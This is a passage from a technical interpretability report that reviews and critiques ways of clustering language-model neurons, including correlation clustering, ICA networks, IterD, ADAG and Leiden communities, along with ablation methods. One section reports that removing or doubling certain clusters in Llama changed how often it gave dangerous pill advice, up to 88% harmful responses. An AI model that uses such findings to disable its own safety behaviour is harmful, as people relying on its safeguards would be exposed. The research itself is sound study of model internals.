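| 1 and 3 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
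| 2 and 3 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A common algorithm, agglomerative clustering, starts with every neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. With "average linkage", the distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs with one neuron from each cluster. If we ignore the sign, neurons 1 and 3 merge first, at 0.1. Neuron 2 joins them at (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3, and neuron 4 at about 0.87. The researcher chooses the distance at which merging stops. A threshold of 0.7 gives the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {4}, while a threshold of 0.2 gives {1, 3}, {2} and {4}.

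If we keep the sign, a threshold of 0.7 gives {1, 2}, {3} and {4}, which separates neuron 1 from neuron 3, previously its closest partner. NeuroX, a software library for analysing neurons, ignores the sign by default because opposite neurons may represent the same knowledge. It also has a second version of the function that should give identical results, according to its documentation, but that version keeps the sign and so would separate neurons 1 and 3.

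### Removing redundant neurons

An early use of this method was to measure how much neurons duplicate each other. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied BERT and XLNet, another early transformer. Their "neurons" were the coordinates of the layers' outputs, 9,984 in each model. They clustered them using average linkage and the distance that ignores the sign, kept one random neuron from each cluster, and trained a new classifier on these neurons for each of eleven language tasks. These are the averages for BERT:

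| Threshold | Neurons kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.8 | 1,050 | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 659 | 72.5% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifiers performed almost as well without 85% of the neurons. Dalvi and colleagues report 92% for XLNet, but that figure covers only the four tasks that label individual words. Across all eleven tasks, XLNet's figure is also about 85%.

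They did not compare their selection with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, so we can't tell how much the clustering helped. Another experiment in the same study suggests that it helped little. On the four word-level tasks, a classifier using only the 768 neurons in BERT's sixth layer averaged about 94%, the same as one using roughly 790 neurons chosen by clustering. On the seven sentence-level tasks, a classifier using only the last layer averaged 85%, the same as one using about 1,900 neurons chosen by clustering.

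Much of the redundancy probably comes from the residual stream. A layer's output is a running total, so a coordinate after layer 6 includes the same coordinate after layer 5, and the two are bound to be similar. The number of clusters fits this explanation. On the word-level tasks, a threshold of 0.7 produced 789 to 795 clusters in BERT, close to the 768 coordinates in each layer. Many clusters may therefore be a single coordinate followed through the layers. Neurons in the MLP's hidden layer aren't linked across layers in this way, so the 85% figure is little evidence of redundancy among them.

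K-means and another standard method gave similar clusters, so the choice of algorithm mattered less than the threshold. As in the probing studies, BERT still ran with all of its neurons, so "redundant" only means that a new classifier doesn't need them.

### Functional networks borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists often use independent component analysis (ICA) to find brain regions that work together. ICA treats a brain scan, which records activity in thousands of small volumes of tissue at once, as a mixture of a few underlying signals and tries to separate them. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They treated each coordinate of the MLP blocks' outputs as a unit, which gave 9,216 units in GPT-2.

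If $x_t$ is the vector of all units' values at token $t$, ICA looks for an approximation

$$x_t \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(t)\, a_k ,$$

where $a_k$ gives each unit's weight in network $k$, and $s_k(t)$ is how strongly that network is active at token $t$. It chooses the networks so that the signals $s_k$ are as independent of each other as possible. Mixtures of independent signals tend towards a bell curve, so the algorithm searches for signals that look as little like one as possible. Liu and colleagues then kept only the units with large weights in each network. Unlike in correlation clustering, a unit can belong to several networks.

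Liu and colleagues first checked whether the networks recur across texts. They extracted ten template networks from a sample of news, Wikipedia articles, maths problems and code, then analysed other texts one at a time and counted the networks that resembled a template. Two networks of equal size counted as similar if they shared more than a third of their units. They found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and only 19 in ChatGLM. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks per text are too few to capture them. That may be right, but the results would look the same if larger models had fewer stable networks.

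Next, they masked the networks. For GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on each task, the scores included these:

| Task | Intact | Random 15% of units masked | Ten networks masked (under 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Film review sentiment | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Duplicate questions | 87.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Answering questions (F1) | 34.0% | 31.5% | 13.4% |

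So the networks contain units that GPT-2 relies on, but ICA also finds networks that matter very little, including most of these ten. On news topics, masking one network of 36 units lowered accuracy to 57.5%, almost as far as masking all ten. Masking any of six others left it above 83%. Even two networks of the same size, 15 units each, had different effects. Accuracy was 84.8% with one masked and 67.5% with the other masked.

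In the two larger models, masking ten networks reduced most scores to about zero. Guessing would get half the answers right on a task with two options, so a score of zero means the model no longer gave usable answers. Examples from ChatGLM confirm this. After one network of 2,925 units was masked, the model responded to a request for a summary with long strings of numbers. Masking a random 15% of the model's units, about 17,000, left the summary fluent. These networks seem to support text generation in general, so the results don't connect them to any particular function.

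The random groups were much larger than the networks, which makes the contrast in damage more impressive. However, the networks may have contained a higher proportion of units whose activations vary a lot. The weights in $a_k$ are on the same scale as the activations, and the procedure that Liu and colleagues describe doesn't rescale the units to equal variance first, so keeping only large weights favours such units. If a few of them are vital to the model, masking them would do great damage whether or not they form a network. To rule this out, the random groups would need to match the networks in activity as well as size.

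Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the units in the networks and masking the other MLP outputs. This usually failed with ten networks, so they extracted up to 512 networks. On news topics, GPT-2 reached 84.6% with 830 units, or 9% of the total. ChatGLM reached 90.4% with 10% of its units, compared with 91.3% when intact. They conclude that about a tenth of the units is enough for acceptable performance. They didn't try keeping random units, so it's unclear whether the units had to come from the networks.

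Some of the scores are also weak evidence that an ability survived. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, Qwen and ChatGLM both scored exactly 69.13% with anywhere from 6,349 to 27,832 units kept, which is what you'd expect if they gave every sentence the same answer. On another task with three possible answers, intact Qwen got only 27% right, so there was little performance to preserve.

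Researchers choose how many networks to extract, and a larger number can cover fewer units and preserve less accuracy. On the grammar test, 256 networks covered 2,109 of GPT-2's units and fully preserved its accuracy of 77.8%. With 512 networks, coverage fell to 1,409 units and accuracy to 60.9%. ICA divides the activity anew for each number of networks instead of adding networks to the earlier ones.

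The same research group has since used ICA to detect copied models. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) extracted 64 networks from each model in a pair and compared how the networks' activity rose and fell over the same text. The best-matching networks had a correlation of 0.95 between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and 0.83 between the chat version and a related model trained on another 700 billion tokens. Models with the same architecture but separate training reached only 0.21 and 0.30. At least some patterns of joint activity therefore survive a lot of further training, but the study didn't test what the networks do.

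### Dividing neurons and texts together

The methods described so far group neurons and leave researchers to work out which texts activate each group. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort neurons and texts into modules at the same time. Each module consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$ on which those neurons are especially active. Every neuron and text belongs to exactly one module. They studied three sizes of Qwen2.5 and use "neuron" in the same sense as this report.

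Let $A_{ij}$ be the average absolute activation of neuron $i$ over the tokens of text $j$, rescaled so that each neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the texts. For a division $F$ into $K$ modules, the method maximises

$$\mathcal L(F) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}}_{\xi(F)} \times \underbrace{\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}}_{B(F)} .$$

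The first factor, $\xi$, is the average activity of neurons on their own module's texts. Maximising it alone could produce one huge module and many tiny ones, so the second factor, $B$, rewards modules of similar size.

There are too many possible divisions to try them all, so the algorithm, IterD, starts from a rough division, such as one from k-means, and improves it. It takes the neurons one at a time and moves each to the module that gives the highest $\mathcal L$, then does the same for the texts. It repeats both steps until nothing moves. No single move can improve the resulting division, but a different starting point might lead to a better one.

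Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering algorithms in two ways. They measured $\mathcal L$, and they tested how well a simple classifier could tell which of seven categories a new text belonged to, given only the average activity of each module. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Modules | $\mathcal L$ in millions, best alternative | $\mathcal L$ in millions, IterD | Category accuracy, best alternative | Category accuracy, IterD |
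|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.9 | 64.6 | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 16.9 | 25.2 | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| 15 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 79.9% | 81.8% |

IterD's higher $\mathcal L$ is expected, because it is the only one of these methods designed to maximise $\mathcal L$. The classification results are more informative. IterD scores highest there too, but only by 2 or 3 points when there are ten or more modules. However, classification is a probing test, and modules full of neurons like A in the dog example could also pass it.

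Researchers can't use the objective to determine how many modules a model has. $B$ shrinks roughly with the square of $K$ even if the modules are perfectly balanced, so $\mathcal L$ always favours fewer modules. $B$ also pushes the modules towards equal size, whatever the model's structure. With ten modules, each has to contain about 50,000 of the model's roughly 530,000 neurons. If translation depended on 2,000 neurons, this method couldn't find them as a separate module.

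To name the modules, Yu and colleagues showed a language model the texts that activated each one most. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether they asked for 10, 15 or 20 modules, and larger modules split into more specialised ones as the number rose. They see this as evidence of a hierarchy of functions in the model they studied. However, they built the dataset from equal numbers of prompts in seven categories, including coding, mathematics and writing. Texts in the same category share vocabulary, so we'd expect to find these groups even if the model had no separate modules for them.

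Other labels, such as "Short, Direct Queries", describe the prompt's format rather than a function. Averaging over tokens could produce such a module by itself. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the first token of every text and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 1 on a text of 10 tokens and 0.01 on a text of 1,000, so the method would assign it to the short texts. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module for information retrieval and direct queries was concentrated in two early layers. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the model handles simple requests in its early layers, but neurons that detect the start of a text might give the same result.

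They did not remove any module from the model or compare their modules with random groups of the same size. "Decoupled" therefore describes the modules' activity, and doesn't mean that damaging the programming module would leave translation intact.

### Why joint activity is not shared function

Neurons that do different jobs can be active together because the things they respond to appear in the same texts. Programming problems, for example, often contain both numbers and headings such as "Input format", so a neuron for numbers and a neuron for headings may end up in one cluster. This is more likely when researchers average activity over whole texts, as Yu and colleagues do, because the two neurons don't have to respond to the same token. With a different corpus, they might fall into separate clusters. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) warn of a similar problem for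 single neurons. They cite earlier work in which neurons with a consistent pattern in one dataset responded to different concepts in another.

Two neurons that respond to the same thing can also push the output in opposite directions. Suppose each unit of activation of neuron 1 in the example adds 2 to the logit of "are", and each unit of neuron 2 subtracts 2. Their correlation is 0.8, so they share a cluster. On input e, they contribute +8 and −6. Removing neuron 1 would lower the logit by 8, but removing both would lower it by only 2. Ablating the whole cluster could therefore make both neurons seem unimportant.

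The sign of the correlation doesn't show whether two neurons help or oppose each other. Neuron 3 falls when neuron 1 rises, but if neuron 1 adds to the logit of "are" and neuron 3 subtracts from it, both changes raise the logit. This is a good reason to ignore the sign when clustering, but then the same cluster can contain neurons that help each other, oppose each other or have no effect. To tell these apart, you need to know what the neurons write, which the activation matrix doesn't contain. Sajjad and colleagues' survey accordingly lists clustering among the methods whose interpretations have no connection to the model's predictions.

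Clustering can also miss neurons that share a function. Neurons for Texas and neurons for California might play the same role in questions about state capitals, but they would rarely be active on the same question. In the dog example, the model needs both neurons B and C to choose the right verb, but C's activation never changes, so its correlation with other neurons is undefined. NeuroX replaces undefined correlations with zero, which would leave C in a cluster of its own. Clustering neurons by attribution scores instead of activity would at least account for their effect on the output.

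## Clustering neurons by their effect on the output

Two pipelines from 2026 cluster neurons by attribution, so a neuron that is active but has no effect, like neuron A in the dog example, shouldn't get into a cluster. ADAG groups the neurons in circuits for a behaviour the researcher has chosen. Neuron community discovery works on ten million pieces of text and doesn't need a chosen behaviour. The team that built each pipeline also tested it.

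### Attribution profiles

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping that they had done by hand for the Dallas question. They trace a neuron circuit for every prompt in a dataset, using RelP and the same cutoff as before. For each neuron in a circuit, they then compute an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = h\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h} .$$

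Here $h$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th token in the prompt, and $\ell_j$ is one of the model's five highest logits. The first list estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each logit. On the Dallas question, for instance, a "Texas" neuron should have a high input score for "Dallas" and positive output scores for "Austin" and "Texas".

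Researchers more often interpret a neuron by looking at the text just before its strongest activations and the tokens its value vector directly promotes. Both methods can miss influence between distant tokens. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token.

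### Keeping opposing neurons apart

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, $p$, and of their output lists, $q$. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. ADAG replaces negative values with zero (written $p^+$ and $q^+$) and takes the harmonic mean. It then averages the result over $C_{ab}$, the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons:

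$$S_{ab} = \frac{1}{|C_{ab}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ab}} \frac{2\,p_c^{+} q_c^{+}}{p_c^{+} + q_c^{+}} .$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high, as these made-up pairs show:

| Pair of neurons | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar inputs, opposing outputs | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Similar inputs, mostly unrelated outputs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
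| Fairly similar in both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An ordinary mean would still link the first two neurons, even though one raises the logits that the other lowers. Removing them together would hide the effect of each. Clustering neurons by activity had the same problem.

If two neurons never appear in the same circuit, ADAG sets their similarity to zero. So neurons for Texas and neurons for California have no direct link, even if they play the same role in different questions.

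The similarities form a weighted graph, which ADAG divides by spectral clustering. If $A$ is the matrix of similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to all the others, the method computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

and finds the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors tend to give similar values to strongly linked neurons. Each neuron thus gets $k$ coordinates, and k-means groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. The researcher has to choose $k$. Arora and colleagues used 64 clusters for the questions about state capitals.

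They compared ADAG with simpler versions and with standard algorithms applied directly to the profiles. One of these was Ward clustering, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. With 64 clusters, the results were:

| Method | Variation in cluster size (lower is better) | Silhouette score (higher is better) | Opposing pairs within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
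| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negative values set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| ADAG without the normalisation by $D$ | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| K-means | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |

Variation is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. K-means did badly, with a variation of 4.16, which is what you'd get if one cluster held about half the neurons and the other 63 shared the rest equally. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer neurons are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. ADAG's score of 0.19 is still low, which suggests that its clusters are not well separated.

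An ordinary mean does nearly as well as the harmonic mean, but leaving out the normalisation produces very uneven clusters with many opposing pairs. The measures also favour ADAG, because they test for the properties it was built to have. None of the alternatives clustered neurons by activity, so the comparison doesn't show whether attribution profiles work better than activity for this purpose.

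### Removing clusters from the model

A more direct test is to set all the neurons in a cluster to zero. The intact model answered the Dallas question with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%. Arora and colleagues removed 25 clusters one at a time:

| Cluster removed | Probability of "Austin" | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | 0.2% at most | "Texas", 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma", 22.1% |
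| "Capital city initiation" | 87.9% | "Texas", 9.3% |
| "Not southern capitals" | 98.4% | "Texas", 1.2% |
| Each of the other 21 | 94.1% to 96.9% | Under 3% |

These results match those from the hand-made groups. Without the first cluster, the model again stops at Texas. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, it partly switches to other states' capitals. Its third choice was "Atlanta", and "Oklahoma" is presumably the start of "Oklahoma City".

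But only one of the 25 clusters changed the top answer, and 21 had little effect alone. Some of these 21 concern places such as Hilo in Hawaii, so they had no obvious role. For others, the high starting probability may hide a real contribution, since lowering the logit of "Austin" by a full point would reduce its probability only to about 91%. Even so, none of the 21 changed the odds of "Austin" by as much as a factor of two.

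The evidence of a general function is strongest for the "capital city first token" cluster. Removing it also made the model answer "California", with a probability of 87%, instead of "Sacramento". When the correct answer was "Atlanta", the probability of "Georgia" rose to 97%, although the model seems to have favoured this wrong answer already. The clusters for single states had less consistent effects. Removing "Los Angeles California" left the probability of "Sacramento" at 89%, so other neurons can apparently identify the state.

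Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Qwen3 32B, which is about four times larger. When they removed each of the 16 clusters in turn, the probability of "Austin" stayed at 99% or more for 14 of them and fell to 2.6% and 1.0% for the other two. One of these two was "Austin Dallas capital", whose label fits the result. The other was "Sacramento S-capitals". Removing it made a formatting marker the model's most likely output, which suggests that the cluster has a broader role than its label implies.

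For addition, Arora and colleagues divided the neurons from 10,000 problems into 256 clusters and studied 18 + 24. Removing or doubling any single cluster didn't change the model's answer of 42. Removing the cluster labelled "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 94%. The model may combine many rough rules for addition, as they suggest, but the result fits equally well if the clusters don't correspond to steps in the calculation.

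These experiments did not include random groups of the same size as a control. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, did include one. They grouped transcoder features, not neurons, in Gemma 2 2B, using fixed rules about how each feature responds to a handful of related prompts. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about 49 other states by suppressing the groups for the state in the question and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 states. Using the same number of random features from the same layers never worked, and using the most influential features worked for at most six states.

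So the effect depended on which features they chose, not just on the number of features or their influence. But some of the amplified groups directly promote the word "Austin", which makes success less surprising. Groups that a human annotator made for the Texas prompt did about as well, succeeding for 38 states. Birardi and Paulo did not compare their rules with a clustering algorithm, because they knew of no standard one for such features.

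### Automatic labels

ADAG also labels the clusters. It averages the profiles of the neurons in a cluster and gives the result to a language model, which writes one description of the tokens that activate the cluster and another of the outputs it promotes. A second model predicts the scores from each description alone. ADAG makes several attempts at each description and keeps the one whose predicted scores correlate best with the actual scores. Another model then condenses the two descriptions into a label of a few words.

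Arora and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with an expert's descriptions of the hand-made groups for the Dallas circuit. The automatic descriptions scored about the same for inputs (0.77, against 0.78 for the expert) and higher for outputs (0.81, against 0.65). The comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because they had already been selected as the best of 20 using the same score.

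A good score doesn't guarantee a correct account of what a cluster does. Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They divided the neurons into 20 clusters and used another model to judge 50 responses after each intervention. Normally, 28% of the responses were harmful. Removing a 13-neuron cluster called "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, in line with its label. But these results go against the labels:

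| Cluster | Intervention | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| "Medication safety deflection" | Removed | 0% |
| "Safety refusal trigger" | Doubled | 66% |
| "Unsafe pill advice framing" | Removed | 56% |

With 50 responses, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The clusters do influence whether the advice is safe, but you couldn't tell the direction from these three labels. The labels can also be unstable. One of ADAG's lists for state capitals labels cluster 36 "Los Angeles California", while another labels it "state tokens".

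*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) found a similar problem with a simpler pipeline. GPT-5 mini reads descriptions of individual units and sorts them into groups, in this case transcoder features from about 200 addition problems. In a sample of 20 circuits, another model could pick out a group's member from ten candidates 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet only 12 of the 1,885 group labels named an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to digits in the prompt or to number output in general.

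They also used ADAG's code to build neuron circuits for 100 questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B, then grouped the neurons with their own pipeline. The pipeline placed 22% of the neurons in a group, compared with 60% of the transcoder features for the same questions. The neuron circuits were larger, so the counts were much closer, at about 32 grouped neurons and 27 grouped features per question. This work used ADAG's circuits independently but did not attempt to replicate its clustering.

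### Finding groups without choosing a task

To find neuron groups that recur across prompts, Shilov and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts taken from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen for things like code and quiz questions. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the final token:

$$a = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right| ,$$

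where $\hat y$ is the model's most likely next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives 150 per prompt. They left out the last two layers because importance there was less concentrated in a few neurons.

Taking the absolute value treats neurons that raise the probability of $\hat y$ the same as neurons that lower it. So, unlike ADAG, this method can put opposing neurons in the same group.

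The next step is to link neurons that often appear in the top five on the same prompts. Raw counts would favour neurons that are important everywhere, so the method uses a z-score, which measures how far a count is above what chance would give. Shilov and colleagues don't spell out their formula, but a simple version assumes that neurons appear independently. Suppose one neuron appears on 1% of the ten million prompts and another on 0.5%. By chance, they should coincide on

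$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.005 = 500$$

prompts, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$. If they actually coincide on 900, the z-score is $(900 - 500)/22.4 \approx 18$.

The method links two neurons if their z-score is at least 8 and they coincide at least five times. The second condition excludes chance links between rare neurons. If two neurons each appear on 100 prompts, the expected number of coincidences by chance is 0.001, so even one would produce a z-score above 30.

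A shared topic can also produce a high z-score. Suppose two neurons have nothing in common except that both appear only on prompts about mathematics, which make up a quarter of the text. Each appears on 1% of all prompts, and therefore on 4% of the mathematical ones. They coincide on about 4,000 prompts, but the formula gives an expected count of 1,000 and therefore a z-score of 95.

### Dividing the graph into communities

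The Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck published in 2019, then divides this graph into communities. The version used here, with an objective called the Constant Potts Model, looks for the division that maximises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs in the same community}} (w_{ij} - \gamma) ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between two neurons, in this case their z-score, or zero if they have no link. Putting two neurons together therefore improves the total only if their z-score is higher than the resolution $\gamma$. Leiden moves single neurons between communities as long as the total rises, refines the communities so that each stays connected, then treats each one as a single node and repeats the process.

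If three neurons have z-scores of 300 for the pair (1, 2), 200 for (1, 3) and 40 for (2, 3), keeping all three together at $\gamma = 64$ gives 236 + 136 − 24 = 348, which is more than the 236 for neurons 1 and 2 alone. At $\gamma = 128$, the three together give 172 + 72 − 88 = 156, while neurons 1 and 2 alone give 172, so neuron 3 drops out. Higher resolutions produce smaller and more tightly linked communities. The two unrelated mathematics neurons, with a z-score of 95, could form a pair at $\gamma = 64$ but not at $\gamma = 128$.

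Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five on more than a fifth of all prompts, and discarded communities of more than 128 neurons.

### Three causal tests

Up to this point, a community is only a set of neurons that tend to be important at the same time. Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on about nine million new prompts from the same kinds of text. For each prompt, they tried communities with at least one member in the top five. They could restrict a test to a set $S$ of the layers that the community covers, and they measured how much each intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities. All three tests had to succeed on the same prompt and the same layers:

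| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the layers $S$ | Required change |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

The change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the intervention. It is zero if the probabilities don't change. If the model was certain of its next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means about 82%.

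The layer necessity test guards against trivial successes. If a layer doesn't matter to a prediction, you can remove nearly all its neurons without harming the prediction, so any group of them would seem sufficient.

A community of six neurons in six layers shows what a clear success looks like. It promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues then took 8,000 random prompts ending in the article and intervened on the six neurons:

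| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all 86,016 neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect, but removing just the six in the community did more damage than removing nearly everything in its layers. Without those six, the other neurons in the layers apparently make wrong words more likely. The six also partly compensate for each other, so removing any single one does little harm.

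### How much the communities explain

The 10.3% of new prompts mentioned earlier are those on which at least one community passed all three tests. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", which means only that in at least one layer, a community of up to 128 neurons, together with the always-on neurons, can replace the layer's whole MLP at the final token. All attention heads, the MLPs in other layers and everything at earlier tokens still work normally. The community accounts for what the MLP contributes in the layers where this replacement works, and the rest of the prediction may depend on parts of the model that nobody tested.

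The share falls to 8.7% if a single community has to do this for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons are enough for 6.7% of prompts under the one-layer criterion. Coverage was almost the same on the prompts used to find the communities, so overfitting to those prompts isn't a concern.

A prompt counts as explained if any community succeeds on any permitted set of layers, so it has many chances to pass. Shilov and colleagues therefore built a random baseline by shuffling neurons between communities within each layer, which preserves each community's size and layers. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the real communities explained 9.9% of test prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. Communities based only on neuron activity, without gradients, did no better than the shuffled ones.

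So correct grouping matters, but shuffled groups still achieve more than a quarter of the coverage. Some of them probably pass because they contain one neuron that is powerful enough alone. The baseline covers only the one-layer criterion, so it's unclear how often shuffled groups would pass for four or twelve layers.

To find out what the communities do, Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra classify the 5,281 that were found at a resolution of 256 and explained at least ten prompts. For each community, they gave it up to 100 of those prompts, along with the studied model's predictions before and after the community was removed.

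| Class | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% | Predicting "each" in "each other" |
| Token suppression | 19.5% | 19.6% | Making "fraction" less likely |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% | Closing parentheses |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% | Promoting football vocabulary |
| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% | Finishing a word that starts with "arch" |
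| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% | Multiplication |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% | Choosing a word after "an" |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% | |

The "common phrases" class covers fixed expressions, but it also includes communities that promote one word after several related triggers or select between near-synonyms. Grammar accounts for few communities but many prompts, because a rule like the one for "an" applies so often.

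Communities for retrieval and computation are the most relevant to claims about how models reason, but they are rare. Only 5.7% of test prompts are explained at this resolution, and these communities account for 2.9% of those, or less than 0.2% of all test prompts. Still, removing neurons in some of them changes the model's output. A 42-neuron multiplication community in layers 18 to 21 helped the model complete "799 = 17 x" with 47. Without it, the model's top answer was 43. Removing seven neurons in another community made the model give a generic word instead of repeating the file name "Delta" from earlier in a text.

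### Limits of the search

The method is applied only at the final token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they appear, and others may add them at the equals sign. The method could find only the second kind, so it couldn't connect the two. This may be one reason so many of the communities handle simple choices about the next word.

At each resolution, Leiden also assigns every neuron to exactly one community, although a neuron may take part in several functions. It might therefore separate neurons that work together or leave a shared neuron out of one of its groups. Pooling the resolutions helps somewhat and changes the results a lot, since the best single resolution explains only 5.7% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues also found that the communities are sensitive to the text used to build the graph. A behaviour without a community may therefore still depend on a few neurons,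 so 10.3% isn't an upper limit.

They did not check all the machine-made labels by hand, and they warn that some may be wrong or too broad. The ADAG results are a good reason to take that warning seriously. However, the coverage figures don't depend on the labels.

No independent team appears to have replicated either clustering method, though both teams have published their code. As their closest equivalent to an external check, Shilov and colleagues compared their results with 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues (2026) had linked to addition by a different method. On addition problems, the 40 neurons with the highest average attribution scores included 17 of the 28. On questions about weekdays, they included 14 of the 15 relevant ones. But the community search keeps only five neurons per layer for each prompt, and two members of Shilov's team also worked on Feucht and colleagues'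 study.

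## Ablation: how it is done and what it can show

Shilov and colleagues set activations to zero in all three of their tests, while Arora and colleagues replaced them with averages. The choice affects the results. Any replacement removes some information about the input and gives later layers a new value to process. Damage after an ablation can therefore mean that the model relied on the neuron, or that the new value disrupted later layers.

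### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers mostly choose among five replacements:

| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole contribution, including the part that is the same on every input | The neuron may never have this value on real text |
| The neuron's mean over a set of texts | Whatever varies across those texts | The mean can fall between the values that the neuron actually takes |
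| Its value on a random other text (resampling) | Whatever varies across those texts | The value can contradict the model's other activations |
| Its value on a paired, slightly altered prompt (activation patching) | Only what differs between the two prompts | Information that the prompts share stays in place |
| The constant that does the least damage (optimal ablation) | Whatever varies across those texts | Researchers have to search for the constant, and it depends on the task |

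Suppose a neuron's usual activation is about 3. It rises to 4 after plural nouns and falls to 2 after singular ones. The rest of the model has adapted to this, so the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals $2(h - 3)$, which is +2 for "The dogs" and −2 for "The dog". If these are the only two possible verbs, the replacements have the following effects:

| Replacement | Logit difference on "The dogs" | Logit difference on "The dog" | Average KL divergence |
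|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | −6 | 2.64 |
| Mean (3) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Random other prompt (2 or 4) | −2 or +2 | −2 or +2 | 0.76 |
| Paired prompt | −2 | +2 | 1.52 |
| Optimal constant (3) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Zero is itself a strong signal here, and makes the model favour "is" by 6, although no real sentence makes it favour either verb by more than 2. The neuron treats the two verbs symmetrically, but a researcher who used zero ablation would see "are" disappear and "is" survive, and might conclude that the neuron promotes "are" and that "is" is the default.

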